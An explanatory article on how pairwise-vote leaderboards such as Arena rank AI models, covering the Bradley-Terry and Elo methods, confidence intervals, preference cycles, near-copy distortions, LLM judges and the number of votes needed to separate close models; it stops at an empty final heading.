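# How pairwise comparison designs decide whether the truly best AI model ranks first

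## Pairwise votes and the Bradley-Terry model

Pairwise comparison means ranking things by judging them two at a time. Chess federations rate players from the results of single games, and psychologists have used the method for about a century to put tastes, sounds and opinions on a scale. Since 2023 it has become one of the main ways of ranking AI models, especially the large language models behind chatbots. A judge reads two answers to the same request and says which is better. A statistical model turns many of these comparisons, or votes, into one score per AI model, and the highest score ranks first.

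The top-ranked model may not be the best one. With too few votes, a weaker model can rank first by luck. An uneven choice of opponents, the rule for counting ties, or judges who share an unusual taste can also put it first. It can even be unclear which model is best, because preferences can be circular, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, a public website. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego opened it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, within the LMSYS research group. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on 50 models (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). By the end of that year it had passed two million votes and 150 models, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). The project has since left LMSYS and become a company,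 first called LMArena and now Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard alone had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026).

### From a prompt to a score

A user types a request on any subject into Arena, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The user picks the better answer, votes for a tie or "both are bad", or keeps chatting with both until one does better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from users who already know the names never count towards the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also removed conversations that mentioned the name of a model or its maker, which excludes votes from users who identified a model by asking who built it.

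Since May 2026, Arena has had a second source of votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it turns a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Voters in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias to keep it out of the scores.

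The basic Bradley-Terry calculation uses only which two models were compared in each conversation and which one won. Arena pools these records and estimates every model's score at once, each with a range of uncertainty. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the public table. Arena also shows new and leading models to users more often than the rest, then reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores.

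It would seem simpler to ask people for a mark out of ten. Chiang and colleagues give the practical objection, which is that nobody can hold a crowd of strangers to one grading standard. One person's 6 is another person's 8. Suppose a mark is the sum of three things: the quality of the answer, the generosity of the judge and the easiness of the prompt. A model that happened to draw generous judges and easy prompts would then get a higher average without being any better. When one judge compares two answers to one prompt, generosity and easiness enter on both sides and cancel. (With random assignment they would also average out of the single marks eventually, but it would take more marks.)

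A pairwise vote records which answer the judge preferred, but not by how much or whether either answer was good. A test with an answer key would not need judges, but much of what people ask chatbots can't be graded with one.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The statistical model behind the scores is much older than the chatbots. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and it builds on work that Ernst Zermelo did in the 1920s, as Clayton notes in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*. It gives each competitor one positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

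P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A competitor three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins three times out of four. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) also gives the formula in a second form, in terms of the logarithms of the strengths. Write α = ln a and β = ln b, and the same chance becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β))

so that only the difference α − β matters. This is the formula of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and ordinary statistical software can therefore do the fitting.

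The Bradley-Terry model assumes that votes are independent given the competitors' strengths, and that those strengths don't change. Because each competitor has a single strength for all its matchups, the model rules out cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. It also requires the odds of A beating C to equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C, which may not hold for real votes. For example, if A beats B two times out of three (odds of 2) and B beats C two times out of three, the model requires A to beat C four times out of five (odds of 4).

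Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. For any given set of strengths, the probability of each vote is the winner's strength divided by the sum of the winner's and loser's strengths. The product of these probabilities over all votes is the likelihood, which the fitted strengths maximize.

A case with three models and 30 votes per pair is small enough to do by hand. Say A beats B 18 times to 12, A beats C 26 times to 4, and B beats C 18 times to 12. In total A has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16. When the 90 probabilities are multiplied together, the likelihood comes to

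a⁴⁴ b³⁰ c¹⁶ / [(a + b)³⁰ (a + c)³⁰ (b + c)³⁰]

The individual results have vanished from this expression. Given the number of meetings per pair, all that matters is how many wins each model has in total. At the maximum the slope in every direction is zero, and for A that condition works out as

44 = 30 × a/(a + b) + 30 × a/(a + c)

The right-hand side is the number of wins the formula predicts for A. The same holds for B and C, so the best-fitting strengths are those that make each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins.

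The three equations can be solved by starting with all strengths at 1 and updating them in rounds. The new value of a is 44 divided by [30/(a + b) + 30/(a + c)], and b and c follow the same pattern with 30 and 16 in place of 44. The first round gives 1.47, 1.00 and 0.53, a ratio of 2.75 to 1.88 to 1. The second gives 3.50 to 2.04 to 1, and the third 3.76 to 2.03 to 1. The ratio converges to 4 to 2 to 1. At those strengths, A's expected wins are 30 × 4/6 = 20 against B and 30 × 4/5 = 24 against C, which add up to its 44 wins.

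| Pair | Actual result | Fitted result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 18–12 | 20–10 |
| A against C | 26–4 | 24–6 |
| B against C | 18–12 | 20–10 |

These 90 votes are about 9,700 times more probable under strengths of 4, 2 and 1 than under three equal strengths, but the fit misses every pair by two wins. A took 60% of the votes against B, and the model puts A's chance at 67% because A's lopsided results against C also affect its estimated strength. Using results against common opponents is the method's great attraction, since it allows a sensible comparison between two models that have hardly met. It is also the main way the method can go wrong. If A's true chance against B is only 60% and A is unusually good at beating C in particular, the fitted 67% is wrong, and more votes on the same schedule won't correct it.

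Here a plain count of wins would have given the same order, because every pair met equally often. On a real platform, some models face mostly strong opponents and others mostly weak ones, so raw win rates are misleading. The Bradley–Terry calculation is still manageable with real platform data. Clayton found that about 1.7 million Arena votes on 138 models reduce to about 22,000 distinct combinations of pair and outcome, and cut the time for the full calculation, including error bars, from 19 minutes to 8 seconds. The theory is harder to scale up than the computation. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys ongoing research on how the estimates behave when the numbers of competitors and votes both become very large.

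### Why only differences count

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 predict the same results as strengths of 400, 200 and 100, because multiplying every strength by the same number doesn't change a/(a + b). On the logarithmic scale, this means adding the same number to every score, which doesn't change the differences between them. The overall level therefore can't be determined from any number of votes, so whoever runs the ranking has to choose it. Chiang and colleagues set the first model's coefficient to zero in their equations, while TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the documentation of a similar platform for synthetic speech, puts the centre at 1500.

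A score therefore means nothing by itself. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's software package for computing rankings, gemini-2.5-pro ranks first with a score of 1124. In Arena's November 2026 table, the same model ranks 95th, where scores are around 1440. Most of those 300 extra points come from a different choice of zero. For the same reason, a model's score can fall over the months without the model getting any worse, and a score of 1797 on Arena's web-development leaderboard is not evidence of a better model than a score of 1507 on its text leaderboard. The scores also cannot show that any of the models is good in absolute terms, because voters compared the models instead of grading each one.

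### Rating points

Arena and most of its imitators report strengths on a scale borrowed from chess. The rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. In natural logarithms that is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, times α, and the chance of winning at a lead of d points is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the example above, A leads B by 120 points and C by 241.

| Lead in points | Odds | Chance of winning a vote |
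|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 to 1 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 30 | 1.19 to 1 | 54.3% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

When two models have nearly equal ratings, each extra point of lead adds about a seventh of a percentage point to the higher-rated model's chance of winning. A user who saw a hundred battles between two models 10 points apart would be unlikely to notice which was stronger.

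The ln 10 in this conversion is easy to leave out. In a post about extensions of its method, Arena described the scaling as multiplying the coefficients by 400 and adding 1000. Taken literally, with coefficients in natural logarithms, a 400-point lead would mean odds of e to one (roughly 2.7 to one), or a 73% chance of winning instead of 91%. A 100-point lead would mean 56% instead of 64%. Some rankings do work this way. The published code of BigCodeArena, a platform for comparing AI models on programming, accepts 10 as the base of its scale but never uses it in the Bradley-Terry fit.

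Arena's own early Bradley-Terry fits did include the factor, and its current intervals agree with the ten-to-one scale. LMArena now computes all its leaderboards with Arena-Rank, and anyone can check the scale using the numbers in the tables. When a model wins about half of its n votes against opponents of known strength, the 95% margin on α is about 3.92/√n. For a model with 2,906 votes, this is 0.073, or 13 points on the ten-to-one scale and 29 on the looser one. Arena gave such a model ±11 points in September 2026. This is probably slightly below 13 because the fit counts ties as half a win for each side, and ties vary less than wins and losses.

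### Elo updates and the order of votes

Many people still call these scores Elo ratings, after the chess system that Arena used at first. Elo processes games one at a time. After each game the winner gains, and the loser drops, a chosen constant K times the difference between the actual and the predicted result. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the games. If A and B start at 1000, K is 32 and each wins once, whoever wins first finishes on 998.5 and the other on 1001.5. A Bradley-Terry fit rates them equal in either order. In chess the dependence on order is useful, because players improve and decline and recent games should weigh more. A language model with fixed weights does neither, and Arena has the whole history of votes, so it doesn't need to update game by game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, the announcement of the switch to Bradley-Terry, reports that the ratings under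 Elo had varied considerably. The team had been steadying them by shuffling the votes and running Elo on 1,000 different orders, which gave stable scores but error bars that were too wide. The new fit produced almost the same ranking with better intervals. It required the team to treat each version of a model as a separate competitor, and two versions of GPT-4 that had shared one entry came out 49 points apart. Companies can still change a hosted model without telling anyone, which breaks the assumption of a fixed strength.

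### A leaderboard from September 2026

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's tables by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed three Anthropic models at the top of the text leaderboard for 31 August to 6 September 2026.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | claude-fable-5 | 1507 ±5 | 27,189 |
| 2 | claude-opus-4-6-high | 1505 ±4 | 72,099 |
| 3 | claude-fable-5.1-max | 1504 ±11 | 2,906 |

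"High" and "max" are settings for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. On 20 September, Arena listed the first two models at 1506 and 1505, within a point of the scores given here. The margins and vote counts come from IT之家.

These standings have since changed. By 22 November 2026, two Google models led Arena's table, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1527 and Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. Claude Fable 5 had slipped to sixth with 1504, Claude Opus 4.6 High was seventh with 1503, and Claude Fable 5.1 Max was ninth with 1502. The September table is still the better running example because its top three models are within three points of each other and the second has 25 times as many votes as the third. The newer table also combines close scores with uneven vote counts, though less severely. On 18 November, the leader had 1526 ±10 from 4,273 votes and the runner-up had 1522 ±5 from 20,779.

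The figure after the ± gives a 95% confidence interval, which for claude-fable-5 runs from 1502 to 1512. If Arena repeatedly collected fresh votes and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score, provided the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model hold. People often read the interval as a 95% chance that the true score lies between 1502 and 1512, but that claim needs further assumptions about which scores were plausible beforehand.

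Arena used to compute its intervals with the bootstrap, which means drawing a new set of votes at random from the actual ones (some votes come up twice, others not at all), refitting the model, and repeating this many times to see how much the scores vary. LMArena has since replaced the resampling with a direct formula. Chiang and colleagues had already come to prefer sandwich standard errors, which gave narrower intervals in large samples and remain valid when the Bradley-Terry model is only roughly right. But if the model is wrong, the interval is for the score that fits best on average over all pairs, and that score may not predict who wins a particular matchup.

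The interval also accounts only for random variation in which votes were collected. If the voters share a bias, or ask for things that a given buyer of AI never needs, more votes of the same kind will narrow the interval around the same unhelpful estimate.

In the September table, claude-fable-5's 2-point lead over claude-opus-4-6-high means that it should win about 503 of every 1,000 votes between them, counting ties as half-wins. The second model's interval, 1501 to 1509, lies almost entirely inside the first's. The third model had joined the text leaderboard only on 2 September, according to the changelog, and its interval of 1493 to 1515 reaches higher than either of the others. Because intervals can overlap like this, Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each score, which it defines as the best and worst rank a model could hold given every model's interval. The rank spread doesn't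 show how likely it is that claude-fable-5, first in the table, was really the best of them, and a reader choosing a model needs an estimate of that.

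## Deciding what "best" means when preferences may form a cycle

Claude-fable-5 led Arena's September table because it had the highest Bradley-Terry strength. That is a reasonable definition of the best model, but there are others, and they can pick different winners from the same votes. Suppose Arena had unlimited votes and so knew the exact chance of every model beating every other. It would still have to choose between at least four definitions of the best model:

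- the model with the highest Bradley-Terry strength
- the Condorcet winner, which beats every other model in more than half of their direct comparisons
- the model with the highest average win rate, or Borda score, which gives every opponent equal weight
- the Copeland winner, which beats the largest number of opponents, by however little

A Condorcet winner beats every other model, so it is always the Copeland winner, the model that beats the most others. Some sets of votes have no Condorcet winner, but there is always a model with the highest average win rate, though others may tie with it.

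Whichever definition of "best" Arena chose, the ranking would apply only to one population of prompts and judges. A 55% win rate for A over B means A got 55% of the votes from Arena's visitors, on the prompts they happened to write. Lawyers asking about contracts might prefer B, and no formula can recover that from the visitors' votes.

### When the definitions agree

Weak stochastic transitivity means the models can be ranked so that each beats or ties every model below it. This rules out cycles, and barring exact ties, the top model is both the Condorcet and the Copeland winner. Strong stochastic transitivity adds that a higher model must do at least as well as a lower one against any third model, so the top model also has the highest average win rate. Fang and colleagues state the strong condition for three models: if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of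 those two margins. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies this condition, so if Bradley-Terry described the votes exactly, all four definitions would give the same winner.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) proved in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that, with unlimited votes spread equally over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks models in exactly the order of their average win rates, even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Under those conditions, the two definitions choose the same model as best. The fit sets strengths so that each model's predicted wins match its actual wins. When all models face the same field, predicted wins rise with strength, so a model with more wins always gets a higher strength.

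### Two winners from the same votes

Let A beat B 55% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time.

| Model | Opponents beaten | Average win rate | Bradley-Terry rating (C set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 55% | 138 |
| B | 1 | 67.5% | 201 |
| C | 0 | 27.5% | 0 |

A beats every other model more than half the time, so it is the Condorcet and Copeland winner. B has the higher average win rate, and a Bradley-Terry fit with equal votes per pair puts it 63 points ahead of A. The fit predicts that B beats A 59% of the time, but B actually wins 45%. Weak stochastic transitivity holds, with the order A, B, C. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because it requires A to beat C at least 90% of the time.

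If B and C never meet, the fit reproduces A's two results exactly and puts A first, 35 points ahead of both. B draws level once the B–C pair has a sixth as many votes as each of A's pairs. The matchup schedule therefore determines who leads, however many votes there are. Tang and colleagues give a five-player example in which an uneven schedule puts the third-best player far above the second-best, even though strong stochastic transitivity holds.

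Numbers like these could arise if B and C were versions of the same model and B fixed an obvious fault in C. Nearly everyone would prefer B to C, but the choice between A and either of them would depend on taste, because A has a different style. Some buyers don't need an average over the whole field. Someone choosing between A and B has little reason to care how badly B beats C, and should probably take A. A company that already uses C and wants the replacement its staff are most likely to welcome should take B, which wins 90% of votes against C, compared with 55% for A.

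*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an even smaller case, with five voters. Two of them rank three models A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But all five voters put A above B, so A wins seven of its ten comparisons while C wins six, and an Elo fit puts A first. Elo isn't obviously wrong here, since two of the five voters rank C last and none rank A last.

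### Cycles and near-copies

If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%, there is no Condorcet winner, because each model beats only one opponent. Each has an average win rate of 50%, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same strength. A reader of the leaderboard could not tell this cycle from three equally good models.

Suppose the maker of B then releases B2, which does exactly as well as B against the others and splits the votes evenly with B. A now beats two opponents and loses to one, so its average rises to 53.3%. B and B2 stay at 50%, and C falls to 46.7%. With equal votes per pair, A leads B by 17 rating points and C by 35, although none of the three original models has changed. A second version of C instead would have put B first, and a second version of A would have put C first.

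Adding near-copies of a model can also change the leader when preferences don't form a cycle. In the example with win rates of 55%, 55% and 90%, B leads on average win rate. Each extra copy of B gives B one more evenly matched opponent and gives A one more opponent that it beats 55% of the time. With six extra copies, B's average drops to 54.4% and A leads.

None of this could happen if the Bradley-Terry model were right, because adding an AI model would then leave the differences between the others unchanged. Where Bradley-Terry is wrong, a company could help its flagship by entering extra versions of a model that the flagship beats more heavily than its rivals do. Removing models shifts the averages in the same way. Even companies with no such intent release dated versions, sizes and reasoning settings of the same model, and a leaderboard that lists each one separately gives that family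 more weight.

Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones, and a rule has "independence of clones" if adding them doesn't affect the contest between the other candidates. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that this property matters more for chatbots than for restaurants, because two answers from a chatbot are often almost the same. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), which studies the same kind of fit in chatbot training, points out that merging duplicates before the fit works only when they are exact. A near-copy, such as an answer with one adjective replaced by a synonym, still distorts the result.

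### Cycles that come from mixing prompts

Pooled votes can form a cycle even when no individual voter's preferences do. Suppose prompts are split equally among coding, writing, and factual questions. From best to worst, the models rank A, B, C on coding; B, C, A on writing; and C, A, B on factual questions. In each comparison, the better model for that kind of prompt gets 80% of the votes. A is better than B at coding and factual questions but worse at writing, so it wins (80 + 80 + 20)/3 = 60% of their comparisons. By the same calculation, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, which produces the cycle described above even though each kind of prompt has a clear best model.

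The pooled winner also depends on the mix of prompts. If more than half are coding prompts and the rest are split evenly, A beats both other models and becomes the Condorcet winner. A platform's "best model" could therefore change because its users changed.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers the same explanation for language models that seem to contradict themselves when choosing between items. Each choice may follow one of several coherent orderings, and pooling the choices creates the cycle. Mixing criteria can also create cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters on models' results in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and found at least one cycle in 51 of its 57 subjects. The search was exhaustive, and a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle under any three of the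 six measures. The result shows that cycles are easy to find when criteria conflict, but not that they affect which model ranks first.

### Cycles in language models' verdicts

Many developers now use a language model to judge answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two such judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on the prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally compares every model with one fixed baseline. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. Across four chosen trios of models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often for the trio of closely matched models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23%. Deciding each of the three preferences by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than guessing. On more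 than 96% of prompts, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences.

Changing the judge's instructions did little to reduce cycles. A structured checklist reduced them slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but produced more cycles.

Averaging over prompts removed the outright cycles. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no trio in which A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. The win rates were still not fully consistent. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If the rates were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

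Departures of this size were enough to change rankings that rest on one baseline. When each of the 20 models was used as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every pair and fitting the Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, but each new model must then be compared with all the others instead of one. Both judges are old by now, and current ones may well produce fewer cycles. A better judge would reduce the ranking's dependence on the baseline but not remove it, because the dependence comes from the design.

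### Tests on human votes

Counting cycles in raw votes overstates how common they are. Three equally good models with an odd number of votes per pair will form an apparent cycle a quarter of the time by luck. A test therefore has to check whether the votes contain more circularity than chance would produce.

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, ACL 2025) reports 393 circular trios in 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models. That is about 1.3% of the 29,260 possible trios, though some pairs of models may never have been compared. SLAM, a smaller dataset with evenly scheduled comparisons, has 2,858 votes on 11 models and contains 19 circular trios out of 165, or 12%. It has only about 52 votes per pair, so a measured win rate is typically off by 7 percentage points, and many of the cycles could be noise. The paper applies a classical test by Kendall to both datasets and concludes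 that the inconsistencies are insignificant. But that test checks whether the judges were choosing at random, so it rules out careless judges and leaves open whether some of the cycles are real.

Their main experiment compared four ranking algorithms on the same two datasets: Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain. Glicko is a relative of Elo that tracks how uncertain each rating is. In the Markov chain, imaginary walkers move between models, mostly toward the winners. They checked whether each final ranking kept the order A, B, C for every trio in which A beat B and B beat C. They also fitted each algorithm on three quarters of the votes and scored its predictions for the rest with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

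| Algorithm | Trios kept in order, Arena | Trios kept in order, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo because its rankings changed with its settings and the order of the votes. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small or evenly scheduled datasets and Glicko for large uneven ones. On SLAM, where all pairs met about equally often, the four algorithms did almost equally well, which suggests that much of the difference on Arena comes from the schedule. The trio measure also counts every narrow majority as correct, so an algorithm scores lower when it corrects a 27–25 result that arose by chance. Neither measure shows which algorithm is most likely to put the best model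 first.

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on 1,493,621 Arena votes covering 129 AI models. If the model is right, extra terms fitted on half of the votes should not improve predictions for the other half. Their first version of the test, which used the fitted strengths as the extra terms, found no misfit in Arena. A version designed to detect circular patterns did find misfit, and luck alone would produce such a result about one time in a thousand. The model also failed the test on chess, Go, tennis and the four other games in the study.

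Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, uses a more direct criterion. Bradley-Terry strengths can reproduce the votes only if the log-odds of each model beating the next add up to zero around every loop of models. In the example with win rates of 55%, 55% and 90%, the log-odds are 0.20 for A over B, 2.20 for B over C and −0.20 for C over A, which add up to 2.20. Xing applied the criterion to human votes from Arena and found a circular component larger than sampling noise could explain. This doesn't show that any three of these models form a cycle, because the sum in the example is non-zero even though A beats both B and C. Mixing different prompts could also produce such a component, as the example with coding, writing and factual questions shows.

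Xing attributes this to limited attention. If voters easily see why B is better than C but hardly notice why A is better than C, every majority can be correct while the fit still puts B above A. The example has this pattern. Under this explanation, A is the best model, but its average win rate is lower because its advantages are hard to see.

The largest study, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), explains part of the misfit differently. It analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that voters judge near-copies more decisively than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For two versions of the same model, the logarithm of the odds was 1.37 times as large as the scores implied (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). The factor was 1.26 for two sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from one company. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 non-tied votes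 against Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention would have the opposite effect, because near-copies should be hard to tell apart. They suggest that two similar answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the vote depends on the few details that differ.

They checked whether a mixture of prompts could explain the effect by giving each model a separate score for each of 20 topics. The factors did not shrink towards 1, although topics this broad can't capture every difference between prompts. They also compared direct results with predictions through shared opponents. For models from different companies, each one-unit increase in the predicted log-odds went with a 0.99 increase in the actual log-odds. So the Bradley-Terry model is close to right on average for unrelated models, and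 its clearest errors are between related models.

Cycles at the top seem rarer than misfit, though the evidence is thin. In an early release of Arena data, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in its selection, so there was a Condorcet winner even though the stricter transitivity conditions failed. GPT-4 was far ahead of the other models then. A cycle is more plausible among today's leaders, which are within a few points of each other, but detecting one would take far more votes.

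### Remedies and what they cost

Ranking models separately for coding, writing and other kinds of task directly addresses cycles that come from mixing prompts. A buyer can then weight the rankings to match their own mix of prompts. But each ranking is less precise because it uses fewer votes. Splitting the votes into ten equal groups makes each confidence interval about 3.2 times as wide, so claude-fable-5's ±5 points would become ±16.

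The usual categories may also be the wrong ones. In *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026) point out that "mathematics" covers both simple recall and long deductions, which call for different abilities. They grouped prompts using both the prompts' wording and the results of model comparisons, then fitted separate Bradley-Terry strengths for each group. These groups scored an average of 17.6 percentage points higher than human-made categories on their measure of ranking quality, which reflects how well the strengths predict new comparisons. But by default the method used seven comparisons per prompt to form the groups, and one more to assign each new prompt to a group. They had enough comparisons because their benchmarks had scored many models' answers to the same prompts, whereas Arena normally gets one vote on a prompt.

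Some voting rules rank the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. The Kemeny-Young method does this by picking the order that contradicts the fewest votes, but it takes too much computation when there are many models. Lanctot and colleagues approximated it with Soft Condorcet Optimization, which gives each model a rating, as Elo does. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the penalty for a vote that contradicts the ratings keeps rising as the gap between the two models grows. In Soft Condorcet Optimization the penalty levels off, so lopsided wins over weak opponents count for less. They proved that the ratings that minimize the total penalty always put a Condorcet winner first if one exists.

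Finding those ratings is harder. On real elections and other rankings with up to 500 candidates, their practical algorithm put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the number of candidates. Above 500 candidates, it did so in only 56% of cases, and Arena, with 427 models, is already near that size. But in simulated tournaments with sparse data, where at least 59% of the pairs had never met, the algorithm came closer to the true order than the alternatives they tried.

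A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability, so it doesn't have to name one winner when there is none. The probabilities are chosen so that no other model would beat a random draw from the lottery more than half the time. A Condorcet winner gets 100%. In the three-way cycle, each model gets a third, and when B2 is added, B and B2 share B's third while A and C keep theirs. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies the method to 23 models from an Arena release of about 136,000 votes. It splits the votes by the language of the prompt because the release had no other information about the voters. However, a buyer who wants one model gets a set of probabilities, and the method was among the least accurate in Lanctot and colleagues' simulations with sparse data.

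Ratings based on game theory also resist distortion by near-copies. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes one example, Nash averaging, which derives ratings from the equilibrium of a game between the models. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) develops equilibrium ratings because redundant models and prompts can bias Elo. Its method handles tens of thousands of prompts but only tens of models, and scaling it further would be difficult.

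No voting rule has every desirable property. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites a proof that any rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner when one exists must sometimes violate population consistency. This property requires that a candidate that wins in each of two separate groups of voters also wins when the groups merge. Under a rule that violates it, a model could rank first on English prompts and first on all other prompts but not first overall, which most leaderboard readers would consider an error.

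A statistical model can also give each AI model several numbers instead of one, so that A can be especially strong against B. For 427 AI models, Bradley-Terry has 426 free parameters, while a full table of win rates has 90,951 separate entries. A statistical model with a few numbers per AI model falls between the two. It can represent cycles, but it needs more data than Bradley-Terry and doesn't produce a ranking by itself.

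### The case for keeping one score

On Arena, the extra numbers have not noticeably improved predictions. Tang and colleagues measured how well several systems predicted each next vote, using a penalty score where lower is better and a coin toss gets 0.693. Elo scored 0.6607, a multi-dimensional version 0.6611, and a plain table of win rates for each pair 0.6619. The multi-dimensional version did predict better than Elo (0.6847 against 0.6898) on Hearthstone, a card game in which some types of deck do well against particular others, so the method can pick up circular structure when there is enough of it. Bakshi and colleagues found that models built for cycles gained almost nothing in predicting new Arena votes. Their own correction for near-copies added only four to six parameters and hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

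A single score is also easier to explain and check, and it uses indirect evidence about pairs of models that have rarely been compared directly. It seems the right default for a public ranking of hundreds of models, with separate tables for the main kinds of prompt. It is a weaker basis for a claim about first place, which concerns only a handful of models, so the operator can also publish the direct results between the leaders. If the model with the highest score loses to the runner-up head to head by more than chance would explain, the operator should report the conflict instead of using the score alone to decide which model is best.

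For the September table, misfit is a minor concern compared with the number of votes. The top three models came from one company, so the findings on near-copies apply to them. But even the largest factor, 1.37, would only widen claude-fable-5's 2-point lead over claude-opus-4-6-high to less than 3 points, which is smaller than the margin of error on either score (5 and 4 points, respectively).

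## Calculating how many votes a given gap needs

In September, claude-fable-5 and claude-opus-4-6-high had almost 100,000 votes between them, but their scores were still too close to show which model was better. Anyone planning a comparison can estimate how many votes it will need. That number depends mostly on the gap, the true difference in strength between the two models.

### Two models compared directly

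Suppose voters cast n votes between A and B, not counting ties, and A's true chance of winning each vote is p. A's share of the votes varies around p from one sample to the next. When p is near one half, the typical deviation, or standard error, is about 0.5/√n.

Under the usual test, model A wins only if its share of the votes is more than 1.96 standard errors above one half, which for n votes means a share above 0.5 + 0.98/√n. If the two models are equal, one or the other will still win by chance 5% of the time.

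The test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the chance of detecting one, and 80% is the customary target. For A's share to clear the bar four times in five, p has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the bar:

p − 0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n = 1.4/√n

Solving for n gives

n = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 in this formula is 1.4 squared, and it matches the 1.96 in the test only by coincidence. Halving the distance between p and one half quadruples the votes needed. For a gap of d rating points, up to about 100, that distance is about d/695, so n is roughly 950,000/d².

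| Gap in points | Better model's chance of winning | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 30 | 54.3% | 1,060 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 19,300 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 |
| 1 | 50.1% | 950,000 |

In the 10-point row, A needs at least 4,846 wins out of 9,500 votes to pass the test. It wins 4,887 on average, with a standard deviation of 49, so it passes about 80% of the time. Raising the power to 95% would take about 15,700 votes. Careless voters pull p towards one half, so separating the same two models takes more votes.

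Using too few votes also exaggerates the leads that reach statistical significance. With 1,000 votes and a true gap of 10 points, A's lead is significant only 15% of the time. A needs 53.1% of the votes to reach significance, which corresponds to a lead of 22 points, so any significant lead for A is more than twice the true gap.

Someone who only has to choose between A and B doesn't need a significant result and can pick whichever model is ahead. With a 10-point gap, the leading model is the better one 82% of the time after 1,000 votes and 95% of the time after about 3,270. An operator needs the full 9,500 votes if they want to announce that A is better and would rather announce nothing than be wrong.

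### Checking a published margin

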